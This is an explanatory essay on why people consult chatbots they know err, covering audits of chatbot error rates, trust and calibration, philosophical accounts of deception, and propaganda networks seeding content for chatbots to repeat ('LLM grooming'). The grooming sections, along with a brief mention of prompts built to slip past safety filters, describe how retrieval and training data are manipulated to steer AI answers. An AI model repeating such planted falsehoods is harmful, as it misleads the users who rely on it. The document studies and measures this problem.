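# Why people consult chatbots they know to be unreliable, and how this differs from being deceived by AI-generated misinformation

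## How chatbots answer, how often they err, and what trust and misinformation mean

A chatbot is a computer program that answers questions in ordinary language. ChatGPT (made by OpenAI), Gemini (Google), Claude (Anthropic) and their competitors run on large language models, which are statistical models of text. About half of American adults use chatbots, and about four in ten use them to search for information, according to a June 2026 Pew Research Center survey cited in States United's *AI and Elections* (2026).

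Much of the public concern about false machine-written text is about deception, as when people come across a fake news article in a social media feed and take it for honest human reporting. A separate argument is about people who choose to consult a chatbot, know that it is a machine and that it makes mistakes, and use its answers anyway. They are using *sought output*, which is text that a person has asked a generative system to produce. The fake article is *unsought output*, generated text that reaches someone who did not ask for it. AI Overviews, the summaries that Google places above its search results, are a borderline case because the searcher has asked a question but has not asked for a machine to write the answer. Sixty percent of American adults say they read such summaries.

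*Misinformation* is false or misleading content, whatever the intention behind it. *Disinformation* is misinformation that someone spreads in order to mislead. Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, counts chatbot errors as misinformation because they contradict the best available evidence, but as a distinct form because nobody intends the falsehood. By these definitions, a wrong voter registration deadline from a chatbot is misinformation, and it becomes disinformation only if someone spreads it to mislead voters.

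### How a chatbot produces an answer

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words and parts of words. Developers train the model on a very large body of text by having it predict each next token and adjusting its internal numbers when the prediction is off. Further training on good and bad answers makes the model respond to questions. When a user types a question, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The program picks one of the likelier tokens, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the answer is complete. Many recent systems generate intermediate reasoning in the same way before they answer.

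The program does not have to look up a fact at any point in this procedure. When the training text repeats a fact many times in the same form, the likely continuation is usually the true one. When a fact is rare, local or recently changed, the model still assigns probabilities and produces a sentence as grammatical and assured as any other. A fluent statement by a language model that is false or has no support in its sources is usually called a *hallucination*. Shao expects hallucinations to persist as long as systems work by next-token prediction, although newer models produce fewer of them.

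A system could avoid some of these errors by declining to answer, but this is uncommon. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism tested eight AI search tools in March 2025 and found them generally bad at declining questions they could not answer accurately (Columbia Journalism Review, *We Compared Eight AI Search Engines. They’re All Bad at Citing News*).

With web retrieval, the software turns the question into one or more searches, fetches pages, and adds passages from them to the model's input. The model then generates an answer from the question and the passages, usually with links. This brings in recent information and gives the user sources to check, but the pages can conflict, be out of date, or be wrong. Shao gives the example of an AI Overview that in February 2025 presented an April Fools' story about microscopic bees powering computers as fact. The model also still produces its wording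 by prediction, so a sentence can go beyond what its source says while the link next to it makes it look supported. According to States United, a study that The New York Times commissioned in early 2026 put the rate of such unsupported answers in AI Overviews at 37% to 56%, depending on the model.

Chatbots also produce references to works that do not exist. In *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information*, a test on a common skin disease, the share of fabricated references ranged from 18% to 50% for ChatGPT-5.2 and from 10% to 58% for DeepSeek-V3.2. Shao cites a study in which the share for ChatGPT was 0.6% on scientific topics with a broad consensus.

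### What the audits found

Researchers measure error rates by putting a list of questions to several chatbots and grading the answers. One of the largest such audits is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (October 2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and Microsoft's Copilot. They used 30 core questions, drawn from those audiences had asked. Journalists graded 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context, editorialising and the separation of fact from opinion.

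Graders in the EBU study found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers. Sourcing was the most common problem, with significant faults in 31% of answers, while 20% had significant accuracy problems. Gemini accounts for many of the sourcing problems, with significant faults in 72% of its answers, compared with below 25% for each of the other three assistants. Each question began with a request to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, which few ordinary users would add. The graders also worked for the organisations whose material the assistants were summarising.

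In April 2026, Nicholas Tiller and colleagues published an audit in the journal BMJ Open of health answers that chatbots gave in February 2025. BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* describes the method. The researchers put ten questions on each of five subjects (cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance) to ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek. They classed an answer as problematic if it could plausibly lead a lay person who followed it without professional guidance to ineffective treatment or harm. By this standard, 49.6% of the 250 answers were problematic and 19.6% were highly problematic, according to HealthDay (2026). But the team had worded the questions to push the models towards misinformation, and acknowledges that this may have overstated the problem.

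Narrower health tests have found lower error rates. *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information* reports on answers about a wrist injury from four chatbots, including ChatGPT 5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Eight of the 44 answers, all from Copilot and Gemini, contained an inaccurate or misleading statement, and none met the criterion for potentially harmful advice. *Examining Artificial Intelligence Chatbots’ Responses in Providing Human Papillomavirus Vaccine Information* covers older models and reports no incorrect information, though some links were broken or irrelevant. Vaccines were also among the chatbots' best subjects in Tiller's audit, which suggests that the topic can matter more than the age of the model.

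The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, tested the major chatbots on elections in 2026. Lawrence Norden, one of the authors, told Hendrix (2026), in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*, that the testers posed as people sympathetic to election conspiracy theories. A third of the responses had a factual error, a third had broken links or misleading citations, and half had at least one of these problems. Every chatbot still disputed every conspiracy theory, so the faults were mostly in details and references. Many of the broken links led to government pages that the Trump administration had removed.

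Three other groups asked chatbots how, when and where to vote. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) reports a test by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports one by the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. States United, also a nonprofit, ran two rounds of tests.

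| Audit | Systems and date | Questions | What counted, and how often |
|---|---|---|---|
| De la Fuente and colleagues | Six models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6; June 2026 | 15 voter questions for each of ten states, chosen partly for changing or disputed rules | False or outdated: 12% of English answers. With incomplete or unclear answers: 29% |
| Gardner | Seven services, including ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and AI Overviews; October 2026 | Exact wording of popular Google autocomplete searches | False or outdated fact: 13.9% of answers on voting logistics. Could make a voter miss a deadline, day or step: 5.9% |
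| States United | ChatGPT and Google AI; autumn 2025 and early 2026 | Routine questions on registration, dates, polling places and candidates | Verifiable factual error: 8.2% (ChatGPT) and 6.9% (Google) in the first round, none in the second |

The zero in the last row needs careful interpretation because the second round covered three states instead of six, and for much of it Google answered election questions with only lists of links, which contained no prose that could be wrong. ChatGPT kept its format and made no factual errors either, but 89% of its answers on who was running for governor left candidates out. The October figures are also in dispute. OpenAI and Anthropic objected to parts of the findings when NPR reported them alongside its own test, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026).

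### Why the rates differ

Much of the spread in error rates comes from how an error is defined. In May 2026 the company Forum AI published a test of four chatbots in which nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained a factual error. Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that the failure rate rose to 90% when the graders also counted bias and the choice of sources. In the EBU data, the rate likewise rises from 20% for significant accuracy problems to 45% for significant issues of any kind and 81% when minor issues are included.

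The questions matter about as much. Excluding sourcing problems, the EBU found significant issues in 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup and 48% of answers about whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war. In the BMJ Open audit, open-ended questions produced 40 of the roughly 50 highly problematic answers. Language also matters. De la Fuente and colleagues judged 71% of English answers accurate and complete, compared with 55% of Spanish ones.

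Error rates also depend on the product and when it was tested. On the same English questions, GPT-5.5 gave accurate and complete answers 89% of the time and Meta's Muse Spark 61%, though the researchers had to collect Meta's answers by a different method. In Gardner's October sample, Claude's answers on voting were wrong or outdated one time in three and ChatGPT's one time in ten. Systems also improve between audits. Among the answers the BBC assessed, the share with significant issues fell from 51% in the first round to 37% in the second. The BMJ Open audit appeared 14 months after the chatbots were tested, so its rate describes products that few people were still using.

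The error rate an ordinary user encounters is an average over the questions that user asks, so common kinds of question count for more. Suppose one question in twenty is of a hard kind that the chatbot gets wrong half the time, and it gets 5% of the rest wrong. The user encounters an error in about 7% of answers (0.05 × 0.50 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0725), while an audit of only the hard questions would correctly report 50%. These numbers are invented, but the same reasoning applies to the BMJ Open and Brennan Center tests, which used leading questions, and to *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, which covered ten states. De la Fuente and colleagues warn against reading their figures as typical of the whole country.

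None of these audits drew its questions at random from what people type into chatbots. Gardner's questions come closest because they copy popular searches word for word, and the results imply that about one in seven answers on voting logistics contains a false or outdated fact. The rate could be higher in real use, because people add personal details and ask follow-up questions, and de la Fuente and colleagues note that a long exchange could shift a model's answers towards the user's own view.

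### Trust, reliance and calibration

Whether a chatbot's errors do any damage depends on what users do with its answers, not just on its error rate. Trust and reliance are easy to confuse here. *Trust* is an attitude, the expectation that a system will help one reach a goal under uncertainty, while *reliance* is the behaviour of acting on a system's output, whatever one's attitude to it.

How much people trust a source can differ from how much they rely on it. Suppose Anna half believes a forecast of a dry afternoon. She leaves her umbrella at home because it is heavy and she would not much mind getting wet, so she relies on the forecast completely. Her neighbour fully believes the forecast but still carries an umbrella, because he always keeps one in his bag. A survey in which people express doubts about chatbots therefore does not show how often they act on the answers.

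If it rains, Anna has followed a wrong forecast. Following a system's output when it is wrong is called *overreliance*. The term describes the outcome, and the choice may still have been sensible. A person who follows a forecast that is right nine days in ten will sometimes get wet but may still do better than one who ignores it.

*Calibration* is the match between how accurate a user thinks a chatbot's answers are and how accurate they actually are. Someone who expects a chatbot to be right on voting logistics about 86 times in 100 would be well calibrated to Gardner's October sample. She would still not know which 14 answers were wrong, because wrong answers can read as smoothly as right ones. To find them, she needs *verification*, which means checking an answer against another source, such as the state's official election website. ChatGPT mentioned such a site in 39% of the answers that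 States United collected in early 2026.

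## The argument that the main risk lies in voluntary use

Before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, few people could ask a large language model a question, which may be why the early warnings were mostly about what someone else might do with one. They expressed a *deception-based concern*, the worry that a text will mislead people about what it is, who made it or why.

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model it had trained on 8 million web pages, but released only a much smaller version. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists the uses the company feared, including misleading news articles, impersonation, fake social media posts and phishing. OpenAI then released larger versions in stages, to give people time to study each one. When it released the full model that November, it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Partners at the Middlebury Institute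 of International Studies had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda, but no one had found extremists doing so.

GPT-3 followed in 2020, and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) tested it as a writer of disinformation. CSET's *Truth, Lies, and Automation* (2021) covers six tasks. GPT-3 needed little human help to write many short messages on one theme, such as climate change denial. To test persuasion, researchers showed survey respondents five messages selected from GPT-3's output, and the share who opposed sanctions on China doubled. This is fairly direct evidence that machine-written text can change opinions, but the researchers delivered the messages themselves. A real campaign has to reach people first, and CSET recommended stopping it at that stage by going after fake accounts instead of trying to identify who wrote a text.

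The warnings intensified after ChatGPT's release. In late 2022 Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neural science at New York University, predicted a "tidal wave of misinformation" in *AI's Jurassic Park moment*. He argued that the systems were unreliable, could automatically produce falsehoods on a huge scale, and cost almost nothing to run. Russian troll farms had spent more than a million dollars a month in 2016, he wrote, while a custom model now cost less than $500,000. One of his examples was a false answer to a user's own question: someone who asks why crushed porcelain is good in breast milk may get an explanation of its nutritional benefits. But he worried mainly about propagandists and scammers, who do not mind if a model makes things up.

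In January 2023 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, prompted ChatGPT with 100 false stories and got false or misleading text for 80 of them, in some cases only after several tries. Many of the prompts asked for an article in the voice of a conspiracy theorist or a state news agency. Brewster, Arvanitis and Sadeghi (2023) explained in *The Next Great Misinformation Superspreader* that they wanted to show what bad actors could do with ChatGPT, not what an ordinary user would come across. The 80% figure therefore does not measure how often ChatGPT answers sincere questions incorrectly.

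A month later, Axios' *Chatbots trigger next misinformation nightmare* reported that the experts it consulted considered bad actors the biggest threat, while the threat from everyday users who spread chatbot errors by accident was "also huge, but not as pressing". The argument that the main risk lies in voluntary use reverses this ranking.

### Where the argument comes from

No single text seems to set out the whole argument, but several authors have stated parts of it. One of the earliest was Ted Underwood, a professor of information sciences and English at the University of Illinois. By early 2021, tens of thousands of people were making up stories with GPT-3 on sites like AI Dungeon. Underwood was enthusiastic about this kind of play in *Science fiction hasn’t prepared us to imagine machine learning* (2021), but he also cited the QAnon conspiracy movement as a sign that people are "only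 too eager to invent parallel worlds".

That October, in *Mapping the latent spaces of culture*, Underwood responded to "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a paper arguing that language models have no access to meaning. He agreed that the models were dangerous, but he suspected that critics who insisted the models did not work would fail to see what people might find them good for, and so how people would use and misuse them. He gave the example of artists who made pictures with CLIP, a model that connects text with images. They knew CLIP did not read like a person and liked it for that reason.

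The artists are an example of *knowing use*, consulting a system while aware that it is a machine and that its answers are sometimes false. But an artist loses little if a picture is wrong, unlike a patient who asks about a drug dose. Underwood also never ranked voluntary use above deception as a risk. The worst outcome he described was deepfakes that create closed subcultures with beliefs nobody can contest.

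*Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021) puts false answers and malicious use in separate categories. It also argues that a model that is right 99% of the time may be more hazardous than one that is right 50% of the time, because people are more likely to rely heavily on the better one. For this to be true, the difference in reliance would have to be large. Suppose people ask both models the same questions, and every wrong answer that someone follows does the same harm. In 100 answers, the better model is wrong once and the worse one 50 times. Even if people follow everything the better model tells them, it does more harm only if they follow fewer than one in 50 of the worse model's wrong answers. This could happen, since few people would keep consulting a source that is wrong half the time. People might also bring more serious questions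 to a model they trust, which would make its errors more harmful. The paper catalogues risks and does not try to weigh them against benefits, such as the good done by the better model's 99 right answers.

In 2023 more people began to see the danger in how users receive chatbots' answers. Chirag Shah, a professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that people tend to trust a chatbot's answer because they see that it "has been constructed for them in the moment". Anupam Guha, who researches AI policy at IIT Bombay, told the Indian news site The Quint that the bigger danger was "ignorance rather than malice", because people might mistake ChatGPT's output for real knowledge and use it unthinkingly. The programmer Simon Willison, in *We need to tell people ChatGPT will lie to them*, blamed science fiction for teaching people to expect a computer that is always right.

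Guha thus agrees that the bigger danger lies with users, but the users he describes do not know that chatbots are unreliable. Willison's remedy of telling people plainly that ChatGPT will get things wrong makes good sense for them, but less sense for people who already know this.

In March 2023, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor drew a related distinction in *The LLaMA is out of the bag* between malicious use, which aims to harm the recipient, and non-malicious misuse, where someone just wants to save time or make money. They listed many non-malicious cases, such as error-filled investment advice on the website CNET, but knew of no documented malicious use outside a research study. *How to Prepare for the Deluge of Generative AI on Social Media*, their later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, describes the harms of non-malicious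 use as at least as important as those of malicious use. However, both essays are mostly about text and images that someone passes on to others. CNET's readers, for example, had not asked a machine for investment advice.

Recent interviews with news users provide the clearest statements that people know chatbots make errors and consult them anyway. These users "know the answers they are getting are not perfect", as Nick Hagar of Northwestern University put it in CJR's *AI Versus Accuracy* (2026). Past inaccurate answers had not deterred the people interviewed for *Where Information Comes From*, by the Center for News, Technology & Innovation.

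### The five premises

Together, these parts make up the following argument:

1. Deceptive AI-generated text adds little harm.
2. People who use chatbots know that the answers are sometimes false.
3. They ask anyway, for reasons that this knowledge does not remove.
4. They then follow wrong answers, and warnings do little to prevent it.
5. This leaves them worse informed than the *displaced source* would have, meaning whatever they would have consulted if the chatbot had not been there.

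The conclusion is that voluntary use is the main risk that text-generating AI poses to what people know.

Premise 1 can rest on different reasons, and some fit the rest of the argument better than others. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that getting a falsehood into people's feeds is much harder than writing it, and that AI only makes the writing easier. They took a similar view after the 2024 elections, concluding in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024) that political misinformation "is not an AI problem". This reasoning is compatible with a large risk from chatbots, because users go to a chatbot for answers, so its errors do not need to be distributed.

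Another possible reason for premise 1 is that people are hard to persuade. This reason fits the argument less well, because it suggests that a chatbot's errors would change few minds too. Its supporters must explain why people would resist a false article but accept a false answer from a chatbot. One explanation is that people often ask because they have no answer yet, so a false answer does not have to overcome an existing belief.

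Disinformation can also reach people through the chatbots they choose to consult. According to *Factuality Challenges in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023), disinformation from websites that use generative AI can end up in the training data of other models. A lie that few people read in a feed could then reach many as the answer to a question. Counting only the original article's readers would understate the harm done by deception.

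Premise 2 is disputed. Santa Clara University's *Certainly, Here Is a Blog Post* points out that OpenAI's launch announcement for ChatGPT warned of "plausible-sounding but incorrect" answers. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in December 2022 that it was a mistake to rely on ChatGPT for anything important. But many users may never have read these warnings. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) says the public has adopted such tools enthusiastically, often without knowing much about their flaws.

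*Regulating Large Language Models* (2024), a report on a roundtable discussion, explains that people can know about chatbots' errors and still follow them because a user can know a model's limitations in general without knowing its shortcomings in the case at hand. Suppose a voter who knows that chatbots err gets a wrong registration deadline from one. She learns nothing new from a notice that chatbots make mistakes. She may also stop noticing it, since users can become desensitised to disclaimers over time, according to *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024).

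None of this yet amounts to harm, since it can be sensible to follow a source that is sometimes wrong, depending on which source it replaces. Suppose the voter asks a chatbot 100 questions about voting and believes every answer, and 10 are wrong. She is better informed than if she had searched the web and come away with 15 wrong answers, but worse informed than if she had phoned the election office and come away with two. The chatbot may also replace nothing. CNTI's *Chatbots for News* (2026) draws on interviews with 53 people in India and the US who use chatbots at least weekly, most of whom used them to supplement other sources, not to replace them.

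### A strong and a weak version

A weaker version of this argument is that voluntary use and deception are different risks that need different remedies, whichever is larger. The research group Forethought takes a position close to this. It distinguishes deliberate disruption by malicious actors from the ways AI could make the world harder to understand without anyone intending it, and does not rank the two.

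The voter with the wrong deadline shows why the remedies differ. Marcus wanted platforms to ban misleading automated content, governments to penalise malicious, high-volume misinformation, and websites to check who is behind an account. None of this would help her, because no fake account is involved and nobody meant to mislead her. A watermark or an AI detector would not help, since she already knows that a machine wrote the answer. Marcus's remaining proposal, to combine language models with databases and other fact-checking tools, could help her by making the answer more accurate.

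The two versions need different things from the premises:

| Premise | Strong version | Weak version |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Deception adds little harm | Needed, unless the harm from voluntary use is very large | Not needed |
| 2. Users know that chatbots err | Needed only to show that *knowing* use is the main risk | Needed only to show that informing users is not enough |
| 3. They ask anyway | Must hold for a large number of people | Must hold for some people |
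| 4. They follow wrong answers, and warnings do little | Must happen often, or when the stakes are high | Some must follow wrong answers; the part about warnings matters only for choosing a remedy |
| 5. They end up worse informed | Must hold on balance, after counting what users gain | Must hold for some kinds of question or user |

Premise 2 matters less to the strong version than one might expect. If Guha is right that users don't know what chatbots are, voluntary use could still be the main risk, but better information might then reduce it. Premise 2 adds the claim that the risk would remain even if everyone understood how chatbots fail.

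The strong version also requires that voluntary use do more harm than deception, and the five premises do not establish this. Even if deception does little harm, voluntary use could do less. Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) consider fears about AI and misinformation overblown. In *Misinformation reloaded*, they accept that chatbots will probably mislead people with low online literacy, but see no "clear route" from there to a significant risk for society. If they are right, it hardly matters which risk is larger. But chatbots have so many users that even a small average loss in each user's knowledge could add up to more harm than a disinformation campaign that few people see. If users instead learned slightly more on average, those gains would add up too.

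## Whether a knowing user can still be deceived

The argument treats voluntary use and deception as separate risks, but they may overlap. A voter who knows that chatbots make mistakes may still believe one that gives her the wrong registration deadline. Whether she has been deceived depends partly on whether deception requires an intention to mislead.

### Intention or effect

On the traditional view in philosophy, deception must be intentional. Someone who gives a voter the wrong election date on purpose deceives her, while a clerk who does so because he misread the calendar only makes a mistake. A chatbot's hallucination would also be a mistake, unless the model has beliefs and intentions of its own, which is highly controversial.

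In *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI* (2024), the philosopher Christian Tarsney proposes judging AI systems by their effects. He argues that a system that can talk people into buying a harmful product is dangerous "regardless of what's going on inside its head". He also wants the standard to cover true statements with misleading implications, as when a politician says that some people may have to pay higher taxes under a plan that will raise everyone's.

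Tarsney calls a statement deceptive about a question if it tends to move a person's beliefs further from those she would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions, meaning that she has seen all the relevant publicly available information and had enough time to think about it. The conditions are only semi-ideal because she may still reason badly. Tarsney doesn't use the truth as the standard because a system could then hide evidence of vaccine side effects and still count as honest, since it would lead people to the correct conclusion that vaccines are generally safe.

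Suppose the voter initially thinks there is a 50% chance that she can still register on Friday. The state's website would show her that the deadline was Thursday, so under semi-ideal conditions she would put the chance near zero. The chatbot answers yes, and because she expects such answers to be right 86% of the time, she raises her estimate to 86%. The answer is deceptive by Tarsney's definition, although she never thought the chatbot infallible. If she had expected it to be right only 60% of the time, she would have moved to 60%, a smaller error in the same direction. Knowing that chatbots err reduces the effect of a wrong answer, but removes it only if she gives the answer no weight, in which case she had little reason to ask.

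Some definitions of manipulation require it to be covert. Tarsney rejects this because advertisements and political messages can manipulate people who recognize them as such. His argument supports the idea that awareness does not fully protect people, although it is about influence on choices, and advertisers intend to persuade.

Tarsney offers his definition as a stricter standard for AI than people apply to each other. The definition is too broad for comparing voluntary use with deception, because every wrong answer that someone believed would count as deception. The claim that deceptive AI text adds little harm would then contradict the claim that wrong answers cause a lot. The deception-based concern is narrower and does not cover the voter, who can be right about what the text is, who made it and why, but still be wrong about the deadline.

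### Bullshit and banal deception

In a 1986 essay, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt described "bullshit" as something between lying and honest error. A liar has to keep track of the truth to lead people away from it, while a bullshitter does not care whether what he says is true, because he has another aim, such as making a good impression. Zhan, Xu and colleagues, in *Banal Deception and Human-AI Ecosystems* (2025), apply the term to ChatGPT on the grounds that language models have no knowledge of the world and so cannot lie.

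The term "bullshit" fits chatbots imperfectly. Developers reward models for accurate answers and connect them to search engines, so their output is accurate far more often than a boaster's talk, even if the program has no concern for truth. Frankfurt also thought that a bullshitter always misleads people about his aim, since he passes himself off as someone trying to get things right. A user who understands that a chatbot predicts text is not misled in this way. The term may describe how the chatbot produced her answer, but it does not explain why she believes it.

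The media scholar Simone Natale's idea of *banal deception* comes closer to an explanation. It refers to everyday illusions that people go along with although they could see through them. Someone who thanks a voice assistant does not think it is a person, but treating it as a conversation partner makes it easier to use. According to Zhan and colleagues, banal deception needs no deceiver with a motive. Designers create a setting that plays on people's biases, including the tendency to treat software as human, and users keep thinking quickly and intuitively. People also tend to believe what they hear until something seems off. The voter would say, if asked, that chatbots make mistakes, but a fluent answer does not remind them of this.

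Zhan and colleagues extend the idea of banal deception from the appearance of a conversation partner to false, outdated and oversimplified content. The voter can remind herself at any moment that she is talking to a machine, but she has to look up a date to find out that it is wrong. Banal deception can therefore help explain why people don't check an answer, but not why wrong answers are hard to recognise.

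The researchers surveyed 220 people in the UK and US about their experiences of deceptive responses from ChatGPT. All had used ChatGPT in the previous six months and said they had received deceptive responses, so the survey cannot show how common the experience is. Participants chose from a list of types of deception: 54% chose oversimplification, 47% outdated information, 40% factual inaccuracies, 27% misleading implications and 16% fabricated stories. Many people would not call an oversimplified answer deceptive, so the survey's idea of deception is much wider than the ordinary one.

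Afterwards, 54% of the participants continued to use ChatGPT, 39% used it less and 7% stopped. The researchers also interviewed 12 of them in January and February 2024. Interviewees described becoming more cautious after a bad answer, though some came to trust ChatGPT more as they saw its advantages. The participants knew from experience that the system makes mistakes, but the study could only record false answers they had noticed, not ones they still believed.

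### Knowing that a source errs and believing it now

Newspaper readers are in a similar position to knowing users. A reader who knows that a newspaper gets one factual statement in 20 wrong can reasonably be 95% confident in each statement. If the errors are independent, a story with 20 statements has only about a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of being entirely correct, so she should also think that the story probably contains an error. Philosophers know a version of this as the preface paradox, after the author who stands by every sentence in her book but apologises in the preface for the mistakes it must contain.

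The reader is therefore not careless or inconsistent in believing a particular statement in a paper she knows to be fallible. Neither is someone who believes a particular answer from a chatbot, provided her confidence matches the chatbot's accuracy.

A newspaper reader who knows that papers print errors has accepted the risk of honest mistakes, but not of fabrication. A mistake misinforms her in a way she allowed for, but a reporter who invents a story deceives her, and it would be odd for him to reply that everyone knows newspapers print errors. Likewise, a person who accepts that a chatbot sometimes gets things wrong has not accepted that a foreign government may have written the web page its answer draws on.

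Errors are harder to notice in a chatbot's answer than in a newspaper article. Thousands of people read the same article, and any of them can ask for a correction. A chatbot's answer usually has one reader, and the next person to ask may get a different answer. Makhortykh, Sydorova and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic lies*, put 28 prompts about the war in Ukraine to Perplexity, Google Bard and Bing Chat in October 2023, four times each. In more than half of cases, the accuracy of the answers to the same prompt could differ between runs. Later systems are more consistent, but a user who asks only once still cannot tell whether a second answer would contradict the first.

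### Unrequested summaries and false attributions

AI Overviews are now the first result that Google's 2.5 billion monthly users see when they search, according to *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026). NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) notes that users cannot turn them off, whereas DuckDuckGo lets people opt out of its summaries. A Google user can scroll past a summary, but it would be a stretch to say she chose to consult an unreliable machine. If she sees that AI wrote the summary, she is not mistaken about its origin either.

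AI summaries can still misinform a user who knows they are unreliable. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) compared 98,020 claims with the pages that the overviews cited for them. The pages clearly supported 84.6% of the claims and supported another 4.4% only by inference. For the remaining 11%, the pages contradicted the claim, disagreed with each other or did not address it, though such a claim may still be true. Overviews contained 13 claims on average, so even a fairly low rate of unsupported claims can affect a large share of overviews.

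People who seek out a chatbot may sometimes get better answers than people who are shown an AI search summary they didn't ask for. NPR and NewsGuard tested both in July 2026 with 30 questions about false stories from Russia, China and Iran. Chatbots left a false story unchallenged less often than the first page of ordinary search results did, while AI summaries did so more often. Google's summaries debunked the stories most of the time, but Bing's usually failed to. Google objected to the method and said that such questions are rare.

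Other searchers do not realise that a machine wrote the summary and may take it for an extract from a page that Google ranked highly. For health questions, Google has long ranked academic and government sites above commercial ones, but *Does the Citation Matter?* cites emerging evidence that AI Overviews may draw on weaker sources than the ordinary results. A searcher who trusts the summary because she trusts the ranking is wrong about who made the text. The deception-based concern is about this mistake, even if nobody at Google intended it and she overlooked a label.

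A chatbot can also attribute a claim to a trusted outlet that never published it. In the same test, NPR asked Meta AI whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers treated in France had stayed there illegally. Meta AI attributed the claim to a report in the French magazine Le Point, but there was no such report. A network of pro-Russian websites and Russian state media had spread a video that impersonated the magazine. The answer mentioned a lack of official confirmation only in its sixth paragraph and at the end.

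This kind of error can occur without a forger. Makhortykh and colleagues suggest that a model may take a false claim from an article that debunks it, leave out the debunking, and present the claim as the outlet's own reporting. They did not test this explanation. They offer it because 36% of Perplexity's answers did not fully agree with the facts as three experts had set them out, even though less than 1% of its references were to sources directly affiliated with the Kremlin.

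False attributions are a particular problem for knowing users. Someone who has learned to doubt chatbots but trusts Reuters will reasonably become more confident in an answer that cites Reuters, because the citation looks like specific evidence. But a chatbot can be wrong about what Reuters reported, just as it can get a date wrong. She knows that a machine wrote the answer, and if it garbled a real article, nobody tried to deceive her, whereas somebody did with the forged video.

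### Propaganda planted for chatbots to repeat

Propagandists can also publish material aimed at chatbots. An essay in Lawfare argues that what AI absorbs and repeats is now a greater threat than what it creates. In March 2025, NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories from the Pravda network, a large group of Kremlin-linked websites, and reported that they repeated the falsehoods in 33% of answers. The Decoder describes the suspected tactic, "LLM grooming", as publishing masses of content to manipulate AI training data.

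In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a study in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) instead blame *data voids*, topics with so little reliable information online that a search turns up whatever else exists. They criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of prompts, for using obscure ones designed to get past safety filters, and for counting answers that flagged a claim as disinformation together with answers that repeated it.

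Their own test used 13 prompts. Five came from NewsGuard, three were about false claims that major news organisations had widely debunked, and five closely matched very specific claims on Pravda sites. On 22 April 2025 they put each prompt to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2, four times from Manchester and four times from Bern, which produced 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5%) supported the false claim. Links to Pravda sites appeared in 34 answers (8%), but only four of those used the links to support a falsehood. About a third of the others presented the Pravda material as one side of "conflicting reports".

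All 34 answers with Pravda links were responses to the NewsGuard prompts or the very specific ones, and none were about the widely debunked claims. Alyukov and colleagues argue that successful grooming would have produced links across all kinds of prompt. But partly successful grooming would also produce this pattern, because a propagandist who floods the web should expect to succeed first on topics nobody else has written about. Their better argument is that the Pravda network copies pro-Kremlin material of every kind and does not seem to aim at obscure topics, though they accept that they cannot entirely rule out deliberate targeting. The sample is also smaller than it looks, because the 416 answers repeat the same 13 prompts.

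Data voids and manipulation can overlap, since a lie can create its own void. The Global Disinformation Index (GDI) gives an example in *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026). Russian state-aligned sites reported that Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, but mainstream news outlets did not, because it had not happened. GDI asked Mistral Large about Volnoye eight times. Some answers stated the capture as fact, some attributed the claim to Russia's defence ministry, and at least one reported no evidence for it.

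GDI deliberately chose questions about data voids and found much higher rates than the Harvard study. Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large repeated a contested or false claim in about 70% of their answers. Of those answers, 28% of Claude's and 48% of Mistral's presented the claim as true, or about 20% and 34% of all their answers to these questions. GDI also blocked 191 sites in a test with Claude. This removed the sites almost entirely from the search results, but the test was too small to show whether fewer answers agreed with the claims.

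The British think tank Demos found a rate between these, according to *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026). Demos tested five models on 50 claims from a fake human rights organisation founded by Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late leader of the Wagner Group. One claim was that Ukraine puts soldiers' corpses in meat products. The models endorsed the claims, repeated them uncritically or treated the organisation as a legitimate voice in 16.6% of answers. Another 30.9% did not mention that the source was under sanctions, and 52% rejected or debunked the claims in some way. OpenAI objected that Demos had tested a retired model available only to developers, and Mistral distinguished its raw models from its finished product.

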